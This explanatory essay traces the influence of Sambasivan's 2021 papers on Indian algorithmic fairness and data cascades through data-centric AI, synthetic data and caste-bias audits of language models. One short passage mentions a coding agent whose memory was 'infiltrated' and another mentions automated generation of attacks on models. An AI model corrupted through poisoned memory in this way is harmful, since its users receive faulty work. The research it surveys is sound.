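# The influence and reception of Nithya Sambasivan's Global South critique of AI fairness

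## What Sambasivan and her co-authors argued in 2021

Nithya Sambasivan is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people build and use technology. Her critique of AI fairness rests on two interview studies that she led at Google Research and published in 2021. It takes the standpoint of the Global South, a loose name for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The byline of Sambasivan (2021), *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond (Research Summary)*, lists her as a staff researcher at PAIR, Google's group for research on people and AI. An online bibliography, *Nithya Sambasivan*, lists at least 46 of her papers from 2007 to 2022, including work on instant loan apps in India.

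Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat social groups justly, and of ways to measure and correct them when they do not. Take a bank that lets a model decide who gets a loan. One popular test, "equal opportunity", looks only at applicants who would in fact repay, and requires the model to approve the same share of them in every group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

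Someone running the test has to decide which groups matter and know who belongs to each. Where the records do not state membership, they can use a proxy, which is a recorded feature, such as a surname, that reveals a person's group. A model can discriminate through proxies even if its data has no column for religion, and an auditor may need the same proxies to detect the discrimination.

American researchers mostly compared groups by race and gender. In India, such comparisons have to include caste, a ranked social identity inherited at birth. Dalits are among those most oppressed by caste. India also has its own long-standing remedy for group injustice, known as reservations. These are legal quotas, provided for in the constitution, for disadvantaged groups in education, public employment and political office.

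### The India paper

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether a fairness method built for one society still works in another, a question known as portability. Their paper, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, appeared at FAccT, a leading venue for algorithmic fairness research. Of the 138 papers that the conference published in 2019 and 2020, they found only one that dealt substantively with a non-Western setting, a study by Vidushi Marda of predictive policing in New Delhi.

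In the India paper, Sambasivan and her co-authors argue that much of the method does not carry over, and that the unfamiliar list of groups is only part of the reason. They point to facial recognition in the United States, where researchers demonstrated unfair results and bans and moratoria followed. That outcome also depended on public datasets, freedom of information laws, companies that responded fairly well to reports of bias, some officials who understood technology policy, and an active press that followed the story. Fairness tests rely on these conditions, and the authors doubt that many of them exist elsewhere.

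The evidence comes from hour-long interviews with 36 experts and an analysis of AI deployments in India based on news reports, policy documents and earlier research. Twenty-four of the experts lived in India, nine in the United States, two in Europe and one in Southeast Asia. Eleven were computer scientists and nine were activists; the others came from law, policy, social science and journalism. All had spent between 10 and 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Sambasivan and colleagues selected them for that experience and treated them as surrogates for a wider community. The paper therefore reports what people who work with poor or oppressed groups have seen, without surveying the groups themselves. It refers to "many respondents" but doesn't give rates. The five authors, all at Google, disclosed that they came from privileged positions of class or caste.

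The first of their three findings concerns distorted data and models. Statistical fairness assumes, usually implicitly, that each record in a dataset corresponds to one person. But Indian women often borrow phones, and many apps identify people by phone number, so one account can mix the behaviour of several people. One respondent had studied lending and found that women overwhelmingly took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives, to avoid what they saw as gender bias in credit scoring. When women's good repayment histories are recorded as men's, a lender could pass or fail the equal opportunity test for reasons that have little to do with how it treats women.

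Other people are missing from the data because about half of India's population had no internet access at the time. Proxies also work differently in India. The paper lists seven axes of discrimination (caste, gender, religion, ability, class, gender identity and sexual orientation, and ethnicity) and the features that may reveal each one. Surnames can reveal caste or religion. Postcodes are useful to American auditors because of past segregation, but they are weaker evidence in cities where slums and expensive houses share a code. Some proxies do not even hold throughout India. One computer scientist remarked that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. Local fixes can also fail. One company, whose facial recognition system served police stations in eight states, retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and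 able-bodied.

Respondents also described double standards among AI makers, who in their view treated Indians as test subjects and gave them few ways to complain. The starkest case is the sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, in cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, whose employers fitted them with trackers carrying a microphone, a camera and GPS. Some women avoided restrooms for fear of the camera, avoided sensitive subjects for fear of the microphone, and waited for the tracker's battery to die before going home. The harm came from the decision to watch these workers at all, and from the power the trackers gave to supervisors from dominant castes. No fairness metric would have caught it, because it didn't come from a model's unequal error rates. Nearly all respondents thought AI makers were socially distant from the people their systems affect, and several described India's AI engineers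 as largely men of privileged caste and class.

The third finding, which Sambasivan and her co-authors call "unquestioning AI aspiration," is that officials, media and lawmakers embraced AI early and in high-stakes settings, with few people in a position to challenge it. Delhi Police used a facial recognition service that reportedly had very low accuracy and could not tell boys from girls. Respondents described how the purpose of one such system expanded from finding criminals to finding missing children to arresting protesters. An official defended the Delhi system by saying, "This is a software. It does not see faith." Sambasivan and her co-authors respond that software that never records religion or caste may still harm some groups most, because other data can act as a proxy for both. They cite 2015 figures in which Dalits and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples) made up 34% of prisoners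 awaiting trial but 25% of the population. These figures describe the justice system rather than the software's results, but they make a skewed result likely enough to be worth checking. Respondents complained that nobody outside could check the system.

Sambasivan and colleagues wrote that local adjustment alone "can be" window dressing. The qualification matters because their own programme begins with technical work. For example, suppose a developer replaces race with caste in the equal opportunity test and adjusts the model until the approval rates match. This changes only the model's outputs. People without phones are still absent from the data, a rejected applicant still has nobody to appeal to, and outside researchers still cannot inspect the system, which is now claimed to be fair.

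That programme has three parts:

- **Recontextualising data and models.** Researchers would test systems along Indian axes and distrust Indian datasets until they have earned trust. This needs resources that did not exist, such as a large public list of Indian names for use in tests. It also means designing for reservations, which nearly all respondents raised as a fairness technique. Indian undergraduate admissions match students to hundreds of programmes at once, by test score, preference and quota. Economists had studied this kind of matching problem; fairness researchers had largely ignored it.
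- **Empowering communities.** Oppressed groups would help to identify problems and to say what fairness should mean, and designers would build for cheap devices, poor connections and users who cannot read.
- **Enabling institutions that hold AI to account.** Researchers would work with civil society, journalists, courts and the state, and would publish their datasets and failures.

Much of this consists of open questions. Sambasivan and her co-authors asked, for instance, what the risks of identifying caste in a model are, but did not answer, although anyone who wants to test for caste bias must settle that question first. They thought that their concerns might hold in other countries, but despite the "beyond" in their title, they studied only India. Their broad contrast between India and the West later drew objections.

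### The data cascades paper

The second study is entirely about missing and misrecorded data, one of several themes in the India paper, and covers the problem from the perspective of the people who build AI systems. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, ten of those in Nigeria. All worked on applications where errors can hurt people or other living things, such as cancer diagnosis, credit, landslide detection and the prevention of poaching. The title quotes one interviewee, a healthcare practitioner in India.

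A data cascade is a chain of compounding harmful effects that starts with a data problem and, unlike an ordinary error, shows up later in an AI system. The worst cascades in the study took two or three years to appear, usually after deployment, and until then the developers had no tool that would detect them.

In one example from India, a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike from records of past attacks. After deployment, the rangers who patrolled the area told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Developers usually check a model by holding back part of the dataset and testing how well the model predicts it. That check would not have exposed the gap, because the held-back part lacked the same attacks and the model could still score well. The rangers were already short of people, and if they had followed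 the predictions, they might have crowded into some areas and left poachers free in others. Sambasivan and her co-authors report this as a risk, not as recorded damage.

They trace this cascade to developers who made decisions about data in a field they did not know. This is one of four triggers identified in their study. The table gives the share of participants who reported each, and the headcounts are calculated from the percentages and group sizes.

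| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-world failures | 54.7% (29) | 56.5% (13) | 42.9% (6) | 62.5% (10) |
| Lack of domain expertise | 43.4% (23) | 47.8% (11) | 57.1% (8) | 25.0% (4) |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% (17) | 30.4% (7) | 57.1% (8) | 12.5% (2) |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% (11) | 17.4% (4) | 35.7% (5) | 12.5% (2) |

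Physical-world failures happen when a model trained on clean data is used in places where dust or rain affects the data or wind shifts the camera. In one Indian road-safety project, a slight camera movement stopped the system from detecting traffic violations. Conflicting rewards arise because the people who collect the data often gain nothing from doing it well. A community health worker in India explained that she was paid 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. In an example of poor documentation, a robotics team in the United States lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format without understanding the context.

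Of the participants, 92% (49 people) reported at least one cascade and 45.3% (24 people) reported two or more. Adding up the four rows gives about 1.9 triggers per participant in Africa, 1.5 in India and 1.1 in the United States. Lack of domain expertise affected 8 of the 14 African participants and 4 of the 16 Americans, while conflicting rewards affected 8 and 2. Sambasivan and colleagues plausibly attribute the regional difference to access to data. Practitioners everywhere could download much the same models, but the Americans could mostly start from existing satellite, sensor and public data, while most of the others had to gather their own through clinics, farmers or patrols, and so depended on other people's knowledge and goodwill.

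Physical-world failures, by contrast, were most common in the United States, at 10 of 16, and least common in Africa. This may be because American participants worked more on ecology and climate, where sensors sit outdoors, though the authors do not test the idea. These failures were the most frequent trigger in the study, and they are not peculiar to poor countries. The paper has a section on data inequality in the Global South, but its main criticism is of how AI developers work everywhere.

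These percentages describe the people interviewed and are not population rates. Sambasivan and her co-authors recruited participants through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, chose them for their relevance, and coded each transcript for the cascades the speaker described. They worked by video and phone during the pandemic and could not observe the projects. Someone who had never noticed a cascade would count as not having had one, while people with a cascade to describe may have been more willing to take part. In the smallest group, one person changes a figure by seven percentage points. The study is good evidence that data cascades occur in many kinds of project and that developers recognise them, but it cannot establish that 92% of AI projects, or even of high-stakes ones, have them.

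Sambasivan and her co-authors blame incentives above all. Careful data work brings far fewer publications, jobs and investments than new models do, and university courses train students on small, clean datasets that someone else prepared. They recommend that employers reward data work in promotions, that conferences treat it as research, and that domain experts take part from the start instead of arriving when a model fails. They also want measures of "goodness of data", because existing scores measure how well a model fits its dataset, which can mean little when the dataset fits the world badly, as in the poaching case. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work in small steps, kept clear records and worked closely with experts and field partners. This suggests that the advice is practical, although well-funded teams find all of this easier.

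In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a post for a general audience, Sambasivan (2021) added open dataset banks and better AI literacy among policymakers to the remedies for poorer countries. She also reported that the study had shaped the advice on data collection and evaluation in the revised PAIR Guidebook, which her group at Google wrote for developers and designers.

Citation counts, the usual first measure of a paper's influence, do not capture an effect of that kind. They also give equal weight to very different uses of a paper. The India paper's total rises by one whether a researcher builds a test for caste bias from its list of proxies, an author names it among a dozen others in an opening sentence about Western bias, or a critic rejects its argument.

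## How researchers took up the idea of data cascades

The data cascades paper appeared in May 2021. That year Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and founder of Landing AI, was campaigning for a similar idea, which he called data-centric AI. He urged developers to spend less effort on models and more on training data.

A competition that Ng and two colleagues ran that year shows what they had in mind. Entrants all received the same model and submitted an improved set of training images of Roman numerals, whereas machine-learning contests usually fix the dataset and ask for models. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022), in *DataPerf*, report that entrants raised the model's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, while people reached 90.2%. The organisers expected entrants to do this by correcting wrong labels, but automated ways of selecting and altering images worked better. DataPerf itself is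 a standing set of such contests, built on lessons from the competition's 2,500 submissions.

The 2021 data cascades paper did not start the data-centric AI movement. Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha (2022), in *The Principles of Data-Centric AI*, credit the surge of interest to Ng's campaign and trace the ideas to older work on data quality. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, also name Ng as the person who spread the idea. Both groups cite the data cascades paper in support of a case that others were already making.

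Some of the overlap arose because the same people were involved. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh, two of Sambasivan's co-authors, also worked on DataPerf, as did Ng. Jarrahi and colleagues close their article with a line from Aroyo describing data as "the most undervalued and de-glamorized aspect" of AI. The line is almost identical to a sentence in the 2021 paper's abstract. That paper also drew on earlier work by Paritosh.

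The paper's influence on conferences is harder to judge. Sambasivan and colleagues had complained that AI conferences kept dataset papers out of their main programmes. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had a track for datasets and benchmarks by the end of 2021, and DataPerf appeared in it two years later. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the decision to create the track, but doesn't show that it did. A separate track is also close to the arrangement that Sambasivan and colleagues had criticised.

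Data-centric AI went against the 2021 paper on one point, the use of model performance to judge data. Jakubik and colleagues hold the model fixed and treat a rise in its score as a sign that the data has improved. They cite the paper on the need to monitor data continuously, then endorse model performance as the measure of data quality in the next sentence. Jarrahi and colleagues call model performance the "ultimate measure of data quality". Sambasivan and her co-authors had argued that such scores give no assurance about the data. The rule works for the Roman numerals because the organisers' test images define the task. It would have failed in the Indian poaching project, where the training and test data were missing the same attacks.

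### What the citations are for

Researchers have used the paper as evidence that bad data is common and harmful, as an argument about incentives and power, and as the source of a concept to apply to new cases.

Researchers most often cite the data cascades paper as evidence, usually briefly. In *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, a survey with roughly 300 references, Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) cite it in one sentence to justify the field, arguing that undervaluing data can trigger cascades, which reduce accuracy and entrench bias. Jakubik and colleagues cite it to show that practitioners overlook data quality, and Mazumder and colleagues cite it once in their introduction. None of these passages mentions India, Africa or unequal access to data.

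DataPerf includes a contest on scarce data, in which entrants choose training samples for recognising spoken words in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. The pool for the target words holds 3,932 English samples but only 685 Indonesian ones. Mazumder and colleagues treat the shortage as a problem to be solved with a better selection algorithm. The contest does not address why some languages have so little data or who would have to record more.

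Companies that sell data services picked up the paper quickly and often repeated its finding that 92% of practitioners had experienced at least one cascade. *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, came out in June, within a month of the conference. It quotes Ng, repeats the 92% figure, reprints the table of regional differences without discussing it, and misquotes "physical world brittleness" as "bitterness". It then offers to let customers "focus on the model work, not the data work", a preference that the interviewee quoted in the paper's title had described as the problem. Tamr similarly uses the paper to promote its "data mastering". Deepgram also repeats the 92% figure, but keeps the point that people who prepare data are often underpaid.

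Fewer works take up the argument about incentives and power. Jarrahi and colleagues take it further than other writers on data-centric AI. They cite the paper four times, including for the claim that developers must stop regarding data as "grunt work" and keep talking to experts and field partners. They also ask for fair pay for the "ghost workers" who label data online, but they leave out the geographical part of the labour argument by not discussing where those workers live.

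This ranking is based on a handful of academic works and company posts, and counting every citing paper could change the proportions. The pattern still makes sense, because a writer who needs a reason to improve data can cite the 92% figure and ignore the rest, while the argument about unequal resources matters only to someone asking who gets to build AI.

### Synthetic data, agents and untraceable failures

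The third use, applying the concept to new cases, matters most for generative AI. In 2020, Sambasivan and her co-authors interviewed developers who mostly worked with data that people or sensors had collected. Developers now also use models to generate data.

Shivani Kapania, a co-author of the 2021 paper, studied this change during an internship at Microsoft. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners and 10 responsible AI experts from 14 organisations across the United States, conducted between May and August 2024. The practitioners used one model to write training examples for another, to invent test questions, or to grade answers. Cost was a large part of the appeal. In one case, a security expert needed up to 45 minutes to produce one sample attack on a model,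 while an automated system produced samples for little more than the price of running it.

Most of the practitioners checked the results by "eyeballing" a few examples. One wanted prompts that reflected a range of social stereotypes but found that every response was about tacos. The instructions had inadvertently included a single example mentioning Mexican food, which overrode the rest. That error was easy to spot, but a subtler one might go unnoticed, particularly if the team has no real data for comparison. Another team accepted synthetic data when the model that generated it gave it a confidence score above 90%, which the participant acknowledged was circular.

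The original argument about incentives holds up well here. Kapania and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on how rewards for model development lead to careless data work, and their participants describe the same pressure. One said that people "just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything was urgent. Generative models increase the temptation to skip validation because a team can produce far more data than anyone can read.

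The study also touches on the Global South, but only briefly. One expert warned that generated data tends to carry the assumptions of a dominant, often Western, culture. Practitioners hoped to fill gaps in their data about minorities, but several found the output inaccurate, and one compared it to a caricature, because models learn mostly from text about these groups rather than text by them. Every practitioner was based in the United States, so the study doesn't show how developers in India or Nigeria use synthetic data. It might ease the shortage that the 2021 paper described, but it would also make these developers depend on models controlled by a few large companies, a risk that Kapania and colleagues raise for small firms in general.

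Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) extended the concept of data cascades in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Between April and June 2026 they interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations; nine of the practitioners worked in automotive and safety-critical AI. The study does not address the Global South, but it is useful for describing three problems that the 2021 account covers only in part.

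The first arises when a team uses a model to check the data it was trained on. One engineer worked with laser scans of roads, in which annotators had marked the lanes. Scripts could not catch a misplaced marking, and nobody could inspect every scan. The team therefore trained a model on the annotations, ran it over the same data and looked for sequences with high loss, where the model's output differed most from the labels. Annotators then reworked those sequences before the next round of training.

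This finds isolated slips, but it can miss a shared mistake. Suppose annotators place every marking a distance *e* to the left of its true position *t*:

label = *t* − *e*

model's prediction after training ≈ *t* − *e*

loss, which grows with the gap between the two ≈ 0

When a model is used to choose which of its own data to correct, it does not flag the errors it has learned, so those errors remain. The 2021 paper did not describe this loop.

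Agent memory is a newer kind of data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, and it may store notes from earlier work and use them later. One architect described a coding agent that behaved strangely after something had "infiltrated" its memory, then recovered when the team cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Inspecting the training data could not have revealed this defect, because it arose while the agent was in use. In most of the 2021 cases, a problem entered when someone collected or labelled data, or when the world changed around a deployed model. With agent memory, the system writes the faulty data itself, and Gopinath and colleagues report that no role in the organisations included responsibility for it. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, so the researchers present this finding as early.

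Other failures are hard to trace to any source. Older driving software had separate modules for recognising objects, planning and controlling the car, so engineers could look for the one that had failed. Newer "end-to-end" models turn camera images directly into driving commands. If a car using one moves off at a red light, the cause may be a faulty image, a false pattern in the training data or something inside the model, and engineers have to run experiments to find out. Gopinath and colleagues add that each team in an organisation is responsible for one dataset, model or check and no one is responsible for how they connect, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

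Sambasivan and her co-authors also found that cascades were hard to detect. But once their interviewees had noticed a failure, they could often name the source, such as a camera that had moved. With end-to-end models, people who notice a failure may still have to search for its source. Their 2021 remedies, clear records and frequent checks, still help, but they depend on someone being able to connect a record to the behaviour it produced.

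The new study also challenges the claim that cascades are largely avoidable. A product owner who analysed 10,000 vehicle crashes realised that the worst ones were missing, because the impact destroys the recording equipment. The participant estimated that the missing tenth accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. More careful work with the same equipment would not recover these crashes, whereas the developers in the poaching project could have learned of a similar gap by asking the rangers earlier. Gopinath and colleagues therefore say they extend the idea of cascades from neglected data work to organisations with mature practices.

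### Does "data quality" hide labour and power?

A different objection is to the term "data quality" itself. It implies a defect in a product, which people usually respond to by fixing the product, and they can then overlook who made it, for what pay and on whose terms. Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang make a broad version of this argument in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022). They ask researchers to examine not only bias but also labour conditions and corporate power in the making of datasets.

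Scale AI's post shows how this can happen. The company plants an error in a task with a known answer and sends it to a worker as if it were ordinary work. Software then scores the worker on whether they fix the error. This may well improve the labels. The post describes the scoring in detail but doesn't mention what the workers earn or whether they can contest a score.

The 2021 paper is much less open to the charge. Sambasivan and colleagues reported that AI projects added data collection to the duties of nurses, patrollers and farmers without adequate pay, while senior managers gained joint publications and media attention. They called data labour "lopsided" and wrote that any idea of data excellence should shift power over data between the Global South and North. They also criticised an economy that uses the South for low-level annotation and data extraction. In the post for a general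 audience, Sambasivan asked that benefits be shared more fairly among data collectors, domain experts and developers.

Part of the objection still stands, because the study interviewed only AI practitioners and relied on their accounts of field workers. Even the health worker's complaint about fixed pay came from a startup founder who had spoken to the worker. In several examples, field staff are described as causing errors by forgetting to reset a GPS app, cutting recordings short or inventing data. Sambasivan and her co-authors attribute such behaviour to poor incentives rather than carelessness, but the harm they trace is mostly to the dataset. They note that high payments sometimes led workers to collect too many samples, which skewed the data. This is useful to developers but leaves open what the work is worth. Their proposals of training, transparency and shared publications could improve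 a partnership without raising anyone's wage.

Sambasivan returned to the subject in a 2022 paper with Rajesh Veeraraghavan on the deskilling of domain expertise, which means treating skilled work as if it needed little skill. Jarrahi and colleagues cite its finding that many AI developers regard annotators as "non-essential" and do not necessarily value their expertise. This shifts the criticism from bad data to how developers regard the people who produce it. It also weakens the idea that better incentives for developers would be enough, since a developer with a strong incentive to get good data may still see no reason to consult or credit the person who collects it.

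Synthetic data makes the question more pressing, because some practitioners use it to avoid dealing with data workers. Kapania and colleagues see a possible benefit, since models could label the violent material that has traumatised annotators. They also ask what will happen to jobs in an industry that often outsources its labelling to the Global South, and whether workers will end up checking machine output. They leave these questions open and acknowledge that interviews with people inside powerful institutions may miss the effects on everyone else.

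## From the India paper to caste-bias tests and policy

The India paper listed seven axes of discrimination and the proxies that may reveal each one. This list was the easiest part of its programme to reuse, because a researcher can put a caste name or a surname into a sentence and see how a language model responds.

A year later, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) built tests of this kind in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They write that they build on the India paper, and they follow its list of axes and thank Sambasivan for "early guidance". One of them, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, also co-wrote the India paper, and all five worked at Google Research, so this was partly a team continuing its own work.

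They added region to the list and dropped class. By region they mostly meant ethnic identity tied to a part of India, such as Bihari or Punjabi, so it overlaps with ethnicity, which was already on the list. They argued that class cuts across the other axes and is not a fixed characteristic. Dropping it makes testing simpler, since the word "Dalit" fits easily into a sentence, while poverty usually shows less directly. But it leaves out a division that mattered a good deal to the experts interviewed for the India paper.

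One of their tests took real sentences from Indian news and magazines, swapped one group's name for another's, and measured how the swap changed a widely used English model's rating of the sentence as positive or negative. Across 1,050 sentences about caste, the ratings fell for "Dalit" and for "OBC", the official abbreviation for Other Backward Classes. In the religion test, they fell for "Muslim" but also for "Hindu", the majority religion, and rose for "Jain" and "Christian". A shorter companion paper, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*, mentions only the Muslim result in its summary of the religion test, which makes the pattern look simpler than it was.

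### The name test

The clearest case of failed portability in this work concerns gender, an axis that American researchers already tested. Bhatt and colleagues compared multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages, with MuRIL, which has the same architecture but was trained on more Indian text. MuRIL did much better on Indian-language tasks.

The test puts a name into an unfinished sentence and records the words the model suggests to complete it. Someone might try "Rahul likes to" and "Pooja likes to", for example, and repeat this with hundreds of men's and women's names. A statistical test then picks out the suggested words that are significantly associated with one gender:

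score = gender-associated words, totalled over all sentence templates ÷ number of templates

A higher score means more gendered associations. MuRIL scored lower than multilingual BERT when tested with 300 American names, such as Mary and John, and so looked less biased, but it scored higher when tested with 300 Indian names.

Bhatt and colleagues explain that as MuRIL became better at recognising Indian names, it also picked up more stereotypes about them. A model that does not associate Rahul with men has little basis for treating Rahul differently from Pooja. A low bias score can therefore mean that the model does not recognise the names, and an auditor who used the American list would have picked the wrong model as the fairer one for India. Adding caste to the list of axes would not have prevented this mistake, because the test already covered the relevant axis, gender, but used the wrong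 names to represent it.

The test covers only two older models and first names typically associated with men or women, and it measures associations rather than harm. Still, it turned an argument based on interviews into a result that other researchers could check.

Their dataset of stereotypes was harder to build. Six annotators from different parts of India judged whether pairs such as "Bihari, labourer" or "Muslim, butcher" were stereotypes widely held in society. At least three annotators agreed on only 15 of the 2,556 regional pairs and 52 of the 1,296 religious pairs. MuRIL again reproduced more of the stereotypes than multilingual BERT did. The researchers also tried to collect data on caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable. They thought the annotators might not have known those communities well enough. The published stereotype data therefore covers only region and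 religion, and omits caste, the axis most closely associated with the India paper.

### Larger tests of newer models

Later researchers managed to cover caste. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, on 85 Indian identities: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. People from different communities first listed stereotypes they had encountered, which five sociologists reviewed. GPT-4o then drafted scenarios from these stereotypes and other topics, and annotators checked the drafts, leaving about 20,000 templates.

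In one type of question, the model reads the same story twice with a different group in each version, perhaps a Hindu and a Muslim pickpocket, and says which is more plausible. To separate prejudice from a general habit of picking certain groups, Nawale and colleagues ranked the groups by how often a model chose them in bad and in good scenarios, and took the difference:

rank shift = rank in negative scenarios − rank in positive scenarios

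If a model ranked a caste 2nd for crimes and failures but 20th for successes, the shift would be 2 − 20 = −18, a strong negative bias. On average, the shift was negative for Dalits and positive for Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranking caste. Choosing at random between two groups and a refusal would select each group 33% of the time. In scenarios about crime, the models picked Dalits in nearly 70% of comparisons and Brahmins in fewer than 35%. They linked Dalits with the stereotypes about them nearly 72% of the time, compared with nearly 40% for Brahmins.

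The wording of a question greatly affected how often models declined to choose an answer. When asked which of two negative stories about caste was more plausible, GPT-4o declined 90% of the time and the largest Llama model less than 1%. When both groups appeared in one story and the model had to say who was responsible, GPT-4o declined 61% of the time and the Llama model 54%. A company that tested only one kind of question could badly misjudge its model.

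*FairI Tales* draws much less on the India paper than Bhatt's tests do. Nawale and colleagues cite the India paper once in a list of studies of Indian bias and once for a general description of fairness. They take neither their axes nor their method from it, so their work is better described as parallel.

The most detailed test of caste in a single setting is about marriage. In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied only caste and income. Each profile appeared with every combination of five castes and five income levels, which produced 5,000 versions. Five models then rated each version from the perspective of a prospective bride or groom of each caste, giving 25,000 evaluations per model. They scored social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability out of 10.

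The table shows the results for social acceptance when the models took a man's perspective and rated women. Caste distance is the number of steps between two people on a five-step scale from Dalit to Brahmin. The last column compares Dalit women's average rating with the average for all women.

| Model | Bonus for same caste | Change per step of distance | Dalit women against average |
|---|---|---|---|
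| GPT-5-nano | +2.40 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.44 | −0.75 | −0.63 |
| Llama 4 | +1.15 | −0.61 | −1.14 |
| Qwen2 (1.5B) | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.78 |
| BharatGPT (3B) | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.27 |

For GPT-5-nano, a Brahmin man's match with a Dalit woman scores about 3.5 points lower than a match with a Brahmin woman. It loses the same-caste bonus of 2.40 points and another 0.27 points for each of four steps of caste distance. Moving the woman from the highest income bracket to the lowest reduced her score by only 0.27 points. Income mattered more in judgments of whether a marriage would last, especially when the model took a woman's perspective and rated men, where being in the lowest income bracket reduced the score by 1.11 points.

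BharatGPT, a small model tuned for Indian languages and contexts, did not rate same-caste matches higher here, but it still rated Dalit women below average. Like MuRIL, it shows that Indian training data contains Indian prejudices. Replacing a Western dataset with a local one therefore addresses only part of the problem that the India paper described.

These ratings are hard to interpret because the prompt asked each model to answer as a 25-year-old of a given caste "who is open to love but comes from a traditional family". A prediction that such a family would disapprove may be an accurate description of prejudice rather than evidence of bias in the model. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Either way, a matrimonial site that ranked people by these scores would have much the same effect on its users.

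They also tried telling two of the models to ignore caste and avoid prejudice. When Llama 4 rated matches from a man's perspective, the gap between its average ratings for same-caste and other matches shrank from 1.61 points to 1.08. BharatGPT's gap shrank from a woman's perspective but barely changed from a man's. Adding such an instruction costs a company almost nothing, but it left much of the pattern in place.

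Naik and colleagues cite the India paper for the claims that remedies for other kinds of bias may not work for caste and that names and locations can act as proxies for it. They also cite the data cascades paper in passing for a remark about caste and digital exclusion, though that was not the paper's subject.

Several other groups have tested models for caste bias. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) tests for both open and implicit stereotypes. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) audits GPT-4 Turbo on caste and religion, going beyond the usual test of a single response. In the press, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), the Italian edition of an MIT Technology Review report, described OpenAI's models as steeped in caste prejudice and noted that India was the company's second-largest market.

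*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), an article from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes tests in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly named Brahmins when asked who is clever. Surnames, which the India paper had warned could act as proxies for caste, had a similar effect. Across thousands of prompts, upper-caste names such as Sharma and Iyer were linked to engineers and professors, and names associated with Dalits to dirt and danger.

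### What the tests left out

Researchers have produced many bias tests. Nawale and colleagues alone cite more than a dozen earlier studies of bias or stereotypes relevant to India. Work on the rest of the 2021 programme is harder to find in this literature.

Bhatt and colleagues say that fairness methods should conform to India's quotas, known as reservations, and their companion paper says researchers should consider how the two interact, but neither paper proposes a method. Standard bias tests are hard to reconcile with quotas. In one *FairI Tales* scenario, a board chooses between two scholarship applicants who differ only in that one is Gond (a member of one of India's tribes) and the other is Marathi. The best answer is to refuse to choose. This is sensible for detecting prejudice, but a university with reserved places has to take group membership into account. A model could therefore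 pass the test and still be useless, or even harmful, in an admissions office. Whether quotas reflect a distinct idea of justice is disputed, but a system that handles Indian admissions has to apply them.

Some researchers have adopted community participation. The people who listed stereotypes for *FairI Tales* drew on their own experience, and three members of Bhatt's group, including Prabhakaran, later helped build a stereotype dataset with community engagement. The India paper proposed a larger role, in which oppressed groups would help decide what fairness means, whereas contributors to a dataset usually supply examples for a question that researchers have already chosen.

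Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, gives reasons why fuller participation is difficult. Ghosh used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to produce 100 images for each of 18 prompts and measured how similar the sets were on a scale from 0 to 1. Images of an "Indian person" had a similarity of 0.77 to those of a high-caste Indian but only 0.37 to those of a Dalit. Although the prompt asked for one person, 81% of the Dalit images showed several people, often at what looked like a protest. None of the 800 images of people from oppressed castes and tribes showed anyone in a collared shirt.

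Ghosh argues that many people in oppressed castes have little access to these tools, which limits the usual remedy of asking Dalits for better data. Those who do have access are likely to be better educated and better off than most, and asking them to represent everyone else puts an unfair burden on them. Some may also have good reason to hide their caste, since disclosure can lead to discrimination or violence.

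More data could also make a model more dangerous. Suppose researchers collect surnames labelled by caste to check whether a hiring system rejects too many Dalits. A model trained on those labels learns to infer caste from a name, and an employer could use it to screen out Dalits. Ghosh therefore suggests, citing the India paper, that deliberately confusing models about caste "might actually be a good thing". This is one answer to a question that Sambasivan and her co-authors had left open, but discrimination by caste is harder to prove when nobody can identify caste in the data.

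Invented cases avoid much of this problem, which may help to explain why there are so many of them. Naik and colleagues could write "Dalit" into a profile without asking anyone to reveal their caste. They suggest that matrimonial sites run a similar check on their own systems:

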